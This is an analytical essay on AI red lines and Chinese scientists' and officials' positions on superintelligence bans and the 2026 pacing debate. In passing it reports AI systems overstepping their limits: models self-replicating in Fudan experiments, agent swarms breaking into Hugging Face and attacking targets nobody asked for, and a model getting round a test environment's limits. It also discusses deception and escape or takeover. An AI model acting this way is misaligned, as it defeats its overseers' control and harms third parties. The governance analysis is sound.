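A red line forbids an outcome. To work as a trigger, it also needs a test that shows when a model has crossed it, a judge whose finding the parties accept, and a response they agreed on beforehand. Self-replication is a good case to check because it is the first of the Beijing lines and seems among the easiest to measure.

In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that some AI models could replicate themselves. They gave the models software tools and told them to copy themselves, and in some trials a model started a working copy without further human help. The researchers concluded that AI had already crossed a red line.

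Critics mostly disputed what the result meant. The experimenters had asked for the copy and supplied the tools, and moving files and starting a program is routine work for a computer administrator. To escape, a model would also have to reach another machine, get enough computing power and avoid detection. These are fair objections to calling the result an escape. But many escapes would require making a working copy, and testing only for a complete escape may give warning too late.

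The Beijing wording forbids a system that is *able* to copy itself without human approval and assistance, which suggests that the models crossed the red line even though somebody had asked them to copy themselves. But a developer could answer that providing the tools was assistance.

No accepted authority could decide between these readings. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory reported that none of the models it tested had crossed the lab's own red lines. The organisers of a separate international appeal for red lines cite a forecast that AI could replicate and spread across the internet in late 2025 at the earliest, with a median estimate of 2027. The Fudan result was at most a precursor under that definition, which requires spreading as well as replicating.

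There was also no agreed response. The report did not oblige the developers to stop training, withhold their next release or even repeat the experiment, and Chinese companies kept publishing stronger open-weight models. In July 2025 Pan Xudong, one of the Fudan researchers, signed the Shanghai statement, which demanded verifiable red lines. His own case shows that verification alone would not be enough, because without an agreed response developers would have no duty to act on a verified finding.

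### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched a separate appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The call asks governments to agree on red lines "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's statement a month later, it doesn't call for a ban on superintelligence.

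Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its *Individual Signatories* also lists Huang Tiejun of BAAI, Tang Jie of Z.ai, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and two more Tsinghua academics, Liang Zheng and Zhan Xianyuan. BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai signed as organisations. Z.ai's corporate signature is more significant than its executives' personal ones, but the appeal's demands are directed at governments, so the company can support it without halting anything. Z.ai still has not published the thresholds it promised in Seoul.

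The organisers deliberately left the choice of lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers' examples include bans on developing systems that can copy themselves without human authorisation or that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. Beijing would probably find some other examples harder to accept, especially a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, although the organisers point out that all 193 UNESCO members have adopted that principle.

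The organisers suggest enforcing the red lines through a treaty, national regulators who license advanced systems, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. One proposed route starts with a coalition of willing countries, perhaps drawn from a G7 process that does not include China. Another goes through the UN, Beijing's preferred forum.

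### Contact with officials, but no endorsement

After the Beijing meeting in 2024, the participants presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is the organisers' account, and the organisers don't name the officials or say which parts the officials liked. The scientists met senior officials again in Shanghai in 2025, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with government officials.

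Several signatories also have official roles or connections. MIRI identifies Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Yao as leaders of CnAISDA, the association that led the 2025 revision of the companies' commitments through CAICT. No serving official of a Chinese ministry appears on the lists for the first four meetings. Wei Kai and Hu Naying are the closest to serving officials on the Chinese side, though a senior executive of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed in Venice.

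The Chinese government has not publicly adopted any of these statements. The state broadcaster CGTN reported the Global Call in *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), and Tsinghua published the London statement in full in Chinese. Both are evidence that the subject is acceptable in public, which is much less than official support. The Global Call's organisers say that Premier Li Qiang, like US Vice President Vance, has voiced support for binding international guardrails, but they give no quotation. None of China's three main international texts on AI proposes binding limits on model capabilities.

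The leadership may also mean something different by human control. Rebecca Arcesati pointed out in DigiChina that an essay in the Party's top theory journal, published the day before Xi's July 2026 keynote, treated preserving human judgement and power as part of human control. A policy based on that idea might focus on how people use AI at work or in government and never address a model that deceives its testers.

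### Do the statements matter if they bind nobody?

Sceptics can fairly object that professors cannot halt a training run and risk little by signing a statement. The organisers partly agree. At the launch of the Global Call, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society said that voluntary pledges were not enough and that the world would eventually need an independent institution "with teeth", according to The Verge Today's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations*. The US government is also an obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation at the 2026 summit in India, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

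The organisers argue that scientists can reach agreement before states do. Their favourite precedents are the nuclear and biological weapons treaties, which rival governments negotiated during the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear arms unofficially and later influenced the treaties. Noema belongs to the Berggruen Institute, which helped to host the Venice meeting, so it is not a neutral source. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), similarly credits unofficial dialogues, including Ditchley and Beijing, with informing later official negotiations.

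The best evidence that the red lines had influence in China is TC260's safety framework. Its first version, published six months after the Beijing statement, warned of a future AI that copies itself and seeks power, behaviors that correspond to two of the five red lines. The committee could have taken these ideas from elsewhere, since AI safety researchers had discussed both for years. It also described them as risks to guard against and did not adopt the scientists' demand that nobody build such a system.

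The Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of December 2026, and they have not yet done so. In September its organisers helped issue AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which objects that companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits". It asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it is safe and to set a common threshold that independent experts verify. Four days after publication, none of the four Chinese organisations that had signed the Global Call had signed the statement.

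## Which Chinese scientists support a ban on superintelligence, and who disagrees?

Two of China's most prominent computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, have signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence. Zeng Yi has told readers of the Party's main newspaper that the usual way of teaching human values to AI would probably fail on a superintelligent system. Other senior scientists disagree, including Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI and said in December 2026 that "development is paramount". The two groups' positions partly overlap, because Gao would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals, and the scientists who fear superintelligence often ask for something milder than a ban.

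### The 2025 statement and its Chinese signatories

The Future of Life Institute launched its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and more than 15,000 people signed it that day. The *Statement* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

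Both conditions must hold before anyone may lift the prohibition, and even then the text doesn't require lifting it. The signatories don't specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, or whether every country's public must agree. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of people thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Public consent is an awkward condition for China, because the Party controls the media and restricts organised dissent, which would make a comparable poll hard to interpret.

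The institute has also defined superintelligence in two ways. The statement's page defines it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. A ban based on "most" would take effect earlier, and a treaty would have to choose one definition.

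The signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell said in the press release that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. On that reading, a Chinese scientist could sign the statement and still support fast development of every other kind of AI.

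Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories of the appeal. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi work on the same questions and have both appeared alongside the institute's president, Max Tegmark, but it is unconfirmed whether either signed. China Daily's introduction to its interview with Zeng mentions the appeal but does not describe him as a signatory.

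| Scientist | Main posts | Advisory role | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of two Tsinghua colleges, one for AI and one for information sciences | A leader of CnAISDA | Signed |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of Baidu | Academic member of Xue's policy institute at Tsinghua | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua | Outside adviser to the State Council; a leader of CnAISDA | Unconfirmed |
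| Zeng Yi | Researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences; president of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A leader of CnAISDA; has served on a UN advisory body on AI | Unconfirmed |

Zhang Peng of Z.ai also signed, but his company wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Many supporters of a ban expect that kind of work to lead to superintelligence.

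### Zeng Yi's argument

On 9 January 2026, People's Daily published a dialogue between Zeng and Peng Fei, one of its commentators, under a headline about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. China Daily ran excerpts in English under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

Zeng distinguishes AGI from superintelligence, which people often conflate. He uses AGI to mean an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches the human level. Superintelligence, in his view, would surpass people in every respect and would be more like a living thing, with its own consciousness. People would not understand many of its thoughts and actions, so they would have less control over it.

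Zeng then argues that a superintelligence could amplify a small flaw in its values into a catastrophe, whereas a chatbot with the same flaw would give some bad answers. He says nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would be "super-malevolent", even if people hope it would be "super-altruistic".

Zeng is fairly optimistic about familiar problems such as leaks of private data and disinformation, because developers can attack a model, repair it, evaluate it and repeat. He doesn't think existing methods will be enough for superintelligence, and he expects the main current method of alignment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to prove ineffective. In that method, people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind of answer they prefer. Zeng gives no detailed reason in the English version, but his definition of superintelligence implies one, since people cannot reliably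 rate conduct they don't understand.

He was blunter at a panel in Washington in April 2026, where, according to MIRI, he said there was no "practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that nobody had given superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding one might take decades. He also signed the Future of Life Institute's earlier call, in March 2023, for a pause on giant AI experiments.

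If Zeng is right, a capability trigger would be a poor way to handle superintelligence itself. A trigger is useful when developers can stop, fix the fault and carry on. If nobody knows how to fix it, they would have to stop indefinitely or go ahead anyway. His premises therefore lead towards a prohibition until somebody finds a method that works.

In the People's Daily dialogue, as translated by China Daily, he doesn't quite draw that conclusion, asking the world only "to slow down a bit". He adds that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent the "reckless" development of superintelligence "in the absence of rules". A government could fulfill that duty by writing rules. He also wants an effective international institution to coordinate governance, because one country might build the first superintelligence alone but could not make it safe for everyone without other countries.

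The halt that best fits these positions would pause work on superintelligence but let work on AGI continue. Regulators would have to distinguish the two, and Zeng's definition would be hard to enforce. He defines superintelligence partly by consciousness, which no inspector can measure, and a system might be dangerous without it. A laboratory could also move gradually from AGI to superintelligence through a series of improved models, without ever starting a project called superintelligence.

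Zeng's remedy is also in tension with the Future of Life Institute's conditions. He would like AI to develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism for itself, because rules imposed from outside may not hold. Such a system might be safe in the way a good person is. But the institute's text also requires superintelligence to be controllable, and a system that acts on its own moral judgement might refuse an order to shut down.

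### Yao, Xue and Zhang in their own words

Yao has described the danger in much the same terms as Western safety researchers. "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people," he said in June 2025, and he called for attention to "existential risks", according to MIRI. These remarks are consistent with signing a call for prohibition, but he did not propose a policy in them.

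Xue has spoken about policy at greater length and sounds far more like an official. Senator Bernie Sanders invited him, Zeng, Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal to the Washington panel. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the four agreed that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome and that current assessments might underestimate the risk. But when Sanders asked what China was doing about the risks, Xue described an approach that leaves little room for a general halt.

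In the transcript, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue says China tries to balance innovation with safety. He says its regulators act quickly and accept that the first version of a rule will have gaps they can fill later. He argues that government and companies should stop playing "cat and mouse" and work on risks together, and that regulators should avoid heavy punishment where a nudge might be enough, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest.

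That exception could cover a dangerous frontier model, but the rest of the approach assumes that mistakes can be corrected. "Learning by doing", as Xue calls it, works for recommendation algorithms and chatbots because the government can observe the harm and amend the rule. Zeng fears an "irreversible" situation, in which there would be no chance to amend it. Both men were at the panel, but Xue did not address this difference.

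Xue disputed that China and the United States are in an AI race and suggested that they work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency protocols. He also proposed "safe zones" where researchers from both countries could cooperate, including by jointly monitoring risks. These would be useful under either kind of halt, but Xue asked for neither. He told the senator that people must do their best to learn to "embrace" AI as a transformative change.

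Zhang has said less in public about superintelligence, but he has signed statements with a wide range of demands. In 2023 he and Zeng signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority but not for halting development. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed it and continued building larger models. Two and a half years later, Zhang signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. In April 2026 he and Yao signed the London declaration of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which would delay the release of models that are too good at hacking.

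That sequence doesn't necessarily show a retreat from the prohibition, because the London meeting was about attacks that people carry out with AI, and a demand about superintelligence would have been off the subject. Yao and Zhang seem to support a prohibition in principle and to have put more of their effort into narrower measures.

### Gao Wen and the case against slowing down

The best-reported Chinese argument on the other side comes from the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, held in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology hosted it with Tsinghua and the National University of Singapore. Xinhua covered the mild opening speeches. Harry Shum, who chairs the host university's council, said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do, and called for clear laws, responsibilities and working standards. Hong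 Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, wanted rules that serve both innovation and the public interest.

The argument about slowing down took place on a panel that the South China Morning Post reported on the next day. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relay the newspaper's account. The panellists were responding to new essays in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI worried about the pace of frontier AI, not to the 2025 statement. Their remarks are therefore evidence of their views on slowing AI in general, and only indirect evidence of their views on a ban on superintelligence.

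Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. "Development is paramount," he said, and regulators should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted them to concentrate on making systems trustworthy. His argument has some force, because people have raised dozens of worries about AI, and a country that stopped for each would never build anything. The harm from stopping is also fairly certain, since patients and businesses would go without better tools, while the size of the danger from AI is disputed.

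But Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives without permission. Superintelligence as Zeng describes it would almost certainly do both. A rule based on Gao's exception might therefore forbid much of what the 2025 signatories want to forbid, without restricting anything else.

How much the restriction would forbid depends on its wording. Large models regularly show abilities that their developers did not plan, so a strict reading of "design limits" could cover ordinary products. Under a loose reading, the restriction would not apply until a model had visibly changed its goals. Gao apparently did not say whether it should stop training, stop release or only require extra safeguards.

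Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, objected to who was calling for the ban. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and steady innovation coexist, and described AI as an engineering system that people build rather than an uncontrollable force of nature. He also called for mandatory incident reporting.

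Gong has a point about interests, because a general slowdown would help the leading companies keep their lead. But market forces aren't neutral either, since they consist largely of companies that profit from moving fast. The aviation comparison supports stricter rules than he drew from it. Regulators approve a new type of aircraft before it carries passengers, and they can ground a whole fleet after a crash. The equivalent for AI would be a licence before release and a power to withdraw every copy. Aviation also became safe partly by studying crashes, and that approach wouldn't work for AI if the first serious accident killed everyone.

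The panel spent much of its time on recursive self-improvement, which participants agreed the industry was already dealing with. According to Kanchwala, Xue, the moderator, warned that even the developers of the most advanced systems might get no notice before a model broke through its limits. If developers cannot predict when a model will exceed its design, Gao's exception, which applies only to such models, may take effect after one has already done so. Xue's warning is a reason to set limits early, although neither Kanchwala nor Faisal reports him saying so.

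A more commercial objection came in September from Huawei, which sells the chips that Chinese laboratories would need to go faster. Its chairman, Eric Xu, said that Chinese laboratories cannot yet see the risks that American ones report and should therefore build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). An Oxford researcher agreed that the laboratories differed in what they could see. Tests on a weaker model will find fewer dangerous abilities, but Xu's conclusion amounts to approaching a danger to get a better look at it, and Chinese companies could learn from American test results without repeating them. Some of the risks were also already visible in China, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 had got around the limits of a British test environment the month before.

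### Scholars with other priorities

Some Chinese scientists take the dangers seriously but think superintelligence is a long way off. Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI, has for years expected AGI in about 2045, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*. He signed the 2023 appeal for a six-month pause, but by mid-2025 he was arguing that the right response to risk was to speed up defences, which he compared to building stronger shields rather than blunting a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

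Logogram points out that BAAI has not produced much safety research, so most of Huang's shields have yet to be built. Superintelligence may also arrive sooner than he forecasts. A prohibition today gives up very little and can wait if superintelligence is twenty years away, but the shields have to be nearly ready now if it is only a few years away.

Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has worried more about present systems. In 2022 he said people had lost control of robots while machine intelligence was still "rudimentary", though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. His examples included biased algorithms and deepfake fraud, and he dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. He wanted thorough evaluation and supervision throughout research, development and use. Logogram notes that Zhang is also chief scientist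 of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress such risks.

Zhang has also argued that a machine that obeys people completely cannot become truly intelligent, because intelligence needs some freedom and initiative. If he is right, nobody could fully meet the 2025 statement's condition that superintelligence be controllable, and the prohibition would be permanent unless scientists settled for partial control.

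Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, is more hopeful that research can close the gap. He wants developers to build AI that is safe by design rather than make it safe afterward. Logogram examined SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main attempt at this, and found that its training is not obviously different in kind from what frontier companies already do. This lends some support to Zeng's claim that there is not yet a workable method for making superintelligence safe.

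Company researchers seem to see the question differently. Thibodeau, writing as jacquesthibs, has the impression that Chinese AI companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that a growing number of Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but that few of them envision a rapid intelligence explosion driven by software alone. People who expect gradual self-improvement have less reason to want a ban in advance, since there should be time to react.

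### Living alongside superintelligence

A third group accepts that superintelligence is coming and wants to negotiate terms with it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University describe its risk as existential in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. They propose "intelligent contracts" between people and machines, with software that would watch for ethical conflicts, suspend them and send them to people for a decision. The scheme depends on the machine continuing to accept human decisions, which Zeng doubts it would do.

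*A Grand Global Collaboration*, by David Daokui Li and Wu, treats AI as a new species with which humanity should coexist, and proposes a regular convention between people and AI systems. Li is a Tsinghua economist who once sat on China's Monetary Policy Committee. He and Wu believe that AI is already conscious because chatbots flatter users to keep them talking and refuse some requests to avoid harm. This evidence is rather thin, since a company can train either habit into a program that isn't conscious.

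Yet the same essay includes one of the stronger calls for prohibition by a Chinese academic outside computer science. Li and Wu want a worldwide "Grand AI Constitution", with real enforcement, that would list the kinds of development humanity refuses to permit and strictly ban the riskiest technologies. They don't say whether the ban would cover superintelligence, but they think AI could reduce humanity to a "subordinate component" of its own system, which would be a good reason to include it.

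Other scholars doubt that the world needs a single rule. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, Dong (2025), who works at Tsinghua, argues that defining AI risk has become a contest between powers. In Dong's account, Americans talk about existential risk from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it, while China challenges Western dominance by calling AI safety a global public good. Without concluding that the dangers are imaginary, Dong proposes letting different systems of governance compete and learn from one another, because a unified framework is "neither achievable nor necessary".

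Letting countries regulate AI differently is sensible for most uses. They can, for example, try different rules for medical chatbots and compare the results. This approach works badly for superintelligence because, if Zeng's fears are justified, one permissive country could endanger even those with strict rules.

### How common are these views?

The people quoted so far are a poor sample of Chinese AI researchers. Signatories choose to sign, forum organisers choose their panellists, and Logogram picked Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo because they were among the most outspoken on safety. Tens of thousands of less famous researchers have never commented publicly on the subject, and a list of signatures can't be used to estimate what share of them would support a ban. A useful survey would have to reach engineers at companies as well as professors, promise them anonymity, and ask separately about slowing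 AI in general and banning superintelligence, since Gao's answers to those two questions might well differ.

The known disagreement is also within one institute rather than between rival ones. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Academic Members* lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Gao, Gong and Zhang Bo as members of the institute, which Xue leads. An official who consulted the institute could hear the cases for and against a prohibition from its own members.

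### Do these scientists influence policy?

Three of the four scientists most associated with the fear of superintelligence help lead CnAISDA. It appeared in the first half of 2025, and researchers at the Carnegie Endowment say some of China's leading AI thinkers built it. Its main visible function is to represent China in discussions with other countries' AI safety institutes. At home, it sponsored the 2025 revision of the companies' safety commitments. According to MIRI, the association describes AI governance on its website as "vital to the future of humanity". It has not called for a ban on superintelligence, and the CAC, rather than the association, has the power to keep a model off the Chinese market.

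The 2025 revision suggests that the leaders' opinions have limited influence on the association's work, which is discouraging for supporters of a halt. Yao, Xue and Zeng have all warned about losing control of AI, yet the revision weakened the companies' promises on that subject. The three may have argued for stronger promises and lost, or judged that companies would not sign them.

Chinese scientists have access to senior politicians. In 2018, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu lectured to the Standing Committee of the national legislature on AI's development and social impact. DigiChina published a translation of the lecture in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). Xue advises the State Council. But scientists on both sides have access, including Gao, who sits on the national advisory committee. His opinion is also easier for officials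 to adopt, because it matches the priority that Framework 3.0 gives to innovation and the Five-Year Plan's interest in AGI. ChinaTalk notes that the plan treats AGI as a separate track from today's large models, so the term can no longer be read as loosely meaning general-purpose AI.

Although People's Daily printed Zeng's warning, he was probably not reciting a new official line, since he was already making the same argument at the UN in 2023. According to Logogram, Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines and sometimes repeat a message they have been told to promote, but they have considerable freedom to say what they think when the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Zeng also took care to fit his warning into existing policy, praising the Global AI Governance Initiative and the coordination of development and safety.

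The newspaper chose the subject of the dialogue, assigned one of its own commentators to it, and published it first in Chinese, for readers at home. This suggests that some editors wanted the public to take superintelligence seriously, but it is weak evidence that they favored slowing down. China Daily had published Dong's essay four months earlier, so state newspapers gave space to both a scientist who wanted a strong international institution to keep superintelligence safe and a scholar who thought a single global framework unnecessary.

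## How did Beijing respond to the 2026 calls for a slowdown, and what has it agreed with Washington?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower progress on the most advanced AI. Two days later China's Foreign Ministry warned against "fear-mongering". The spokesman did not say that China would refuse to slow down, but most newspapers took the warning as a refusal. Later that month Presidents Xi and Trump confirmed a government dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Nothing they have announced requires either country to test a model, delay its release or stop its training.

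### What Amodei proposed

The call came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer and a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. Four days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had become better at building the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since about the summer. That progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

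He asked for neither a prohibition nor a capability trigger. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted a limit on speed, under which companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outsiders, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for its rivals.
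2. Democratic coordination: companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination: the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

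This could work somewhat like a trigger, since a company might have to wait before going further if its evaluators were not satisfied. But none of the three steps specifies what AI capability would start the wait or what test result would end it.

Other company heads endorsed the essay the same day. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after it appeared, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) accepts that the worry is real but thinks the messages looked almost coordinated, and warns readers not to overlook the companies' financial and political interests.

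### What the plan would mean for China

Amodei wanted "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and wrote that it would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Until China cooperated, he said, any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). He warned that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than that.

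*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes why Amodei feared a Chinese lead. He expected Chinese projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. He thought that even if they avoided those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore recommended that the United States not sell China AI chips or the equipment to make them. He also wanted a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic had already argued in May for tighter controls on the computing power available to Chinese laboratories.

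The chip controls exist partly because the American lead is short. Amodei hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. If the lead is still roughly six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, it would cover only part of that time. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown. Chip controls might lengthen the lead, but they also give Beijing a reason not to join a slowdown.

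Beijing could easily see the plan as an invitation to slow down while staying in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) predicts that China will not accept a pacing deal that makes second place permanent, and wants Washington to be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both sides. Bauschard worries more about the effects of an overwhelming American lead, and cites a 2025 warning that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work before the advantage became durable. These are American inferences about Chinese motives, but they fit Beijing's long-standing complaints about export controls.

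In a television interview after the essay, Amodei said that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to produce biological weapons. Such a treaty would ban one use of AI without limiting the pace of development.

### The Foreign Ministry's answer

Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded at a regular press briefing on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports him as saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He also said that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

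In *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, Rao (2026) treats this as a dismissal. That is a reasonable reading of the tone, but neither statement mentions speed. "Fear-mongering" presumably refers to American companies' warnings, and "confrontation" fits a plan that would keep China behind. "Vicious competition" is harder to interpret because it could be a complaint about the race itself, like the one Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made at Davos in 2025. Guo neither refused a slowdown nor set conditions for one.

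Other parts of the Chinese state were also publishing warnings. Chen Yixin's essay on AI and national security had appeared the day before, and TC260 released Framework 3.0 on the day Guo spoke. In the framework's preface, TC260 expresses concern about recursive self-improvement, which was also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. The News International reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government.

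Catherine Thorbecke emphasises the differences in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), arguing that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. She notes that Chen did not mention human extinction. Evidence from the standards committee supports Wagner's view, while evidence from the security ministry supports Thorbecke's, and the two bodies may have different worries.

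### Three possible objections

Beijing might object to slowing down at all, to letting American companies set the terms, or to accepting limits while Washington withholds chips. A better offer could resolve the objections about terms and chips, but probably not an objection to slowing down.

Some official positions support the idea that Beijing objects to any slowdown. TC260 ranks innovation first, and Guo proposed more development. The News International adds that the latest Five-Year Plan makes AI adoption a main development strategy, and that local governments attract AI businesses with funding and cheaper rent. At the Hong Kong forum in December, Gao Wen rejected slowing down more bluntly than any of these officials. But much of the official programme is about using AI in factories and offices, which companies could keep doing with existing models while frontier training slowed. The September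 statements also don't commit China to carrying on if the Americans stopped.

Analysts and scholars have been more explicit than officials about the companies' role. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told The Guardian that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, and called AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing would not risk. An article from a centre at Fudan University about an earlier Amodei essay examines the commercial interests behind Anthropic's policy positions and the gap between technology companies' safety claims and their concrete interests. Guo's accusation of "fear-mongering" implies a similar suspicion, though he named no company in the remarks Xinhua quoted.

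A proposal from the American government might overcome this objection, but there was no such proposal in September. Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" in the week after the essay. Guo was answering an idea that Washington had not adopted, so even a favourable reply would not have started a negotiation.

The objection to chip controls has the firmest basis in official texts, appearing in the 2023 Initiative, Chen's essay and Framework 3.0. Guo did not mention chips on 14 September, so linking this objection to pacing is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Washington could find out whether Beijing also objects to slowing down as such only by offering a slowdown that both governments had drafted and that did not depend on chip controls.

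Some Chinese scholars had regretted the politics around AI before Amodei wrote. In May, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) released a podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Its introduction says that for two years the narrative of "strategic competition" had increasingly shaped discussions between the two countries, while AI created shared risks that no country could handle alone. A later article on the CISS site urges both governments to move quickly and says frontier laboratories in both countries are starting to agree on the importance of safety, citing Hassabis and Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as examples. This supports cooperation on risks but doesn't endorse a slowdown.

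### The May summit in Beijing

The official talks began before the debate about slowing AI development. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May, after which China's Foreign Ministry said the two presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as a promise to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. The previous round was in May 2024, some months before the two countries pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons.

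The American account was more specific about the purpose of the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements. Semafor reported that he told CNBC the two sides would work out best practices to stop "nonstate actors" from getting hold of the models. He also called the United States the undisputed leader in AI.

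Criminals and terrorists are an easy first subject for the two governments, since neither wants them to have a powerful hacking tool. But if the governments took Bessent's aim seriously, the resulting practices would restrict open-weight releases, which would affect Chinese companies more than American ones.

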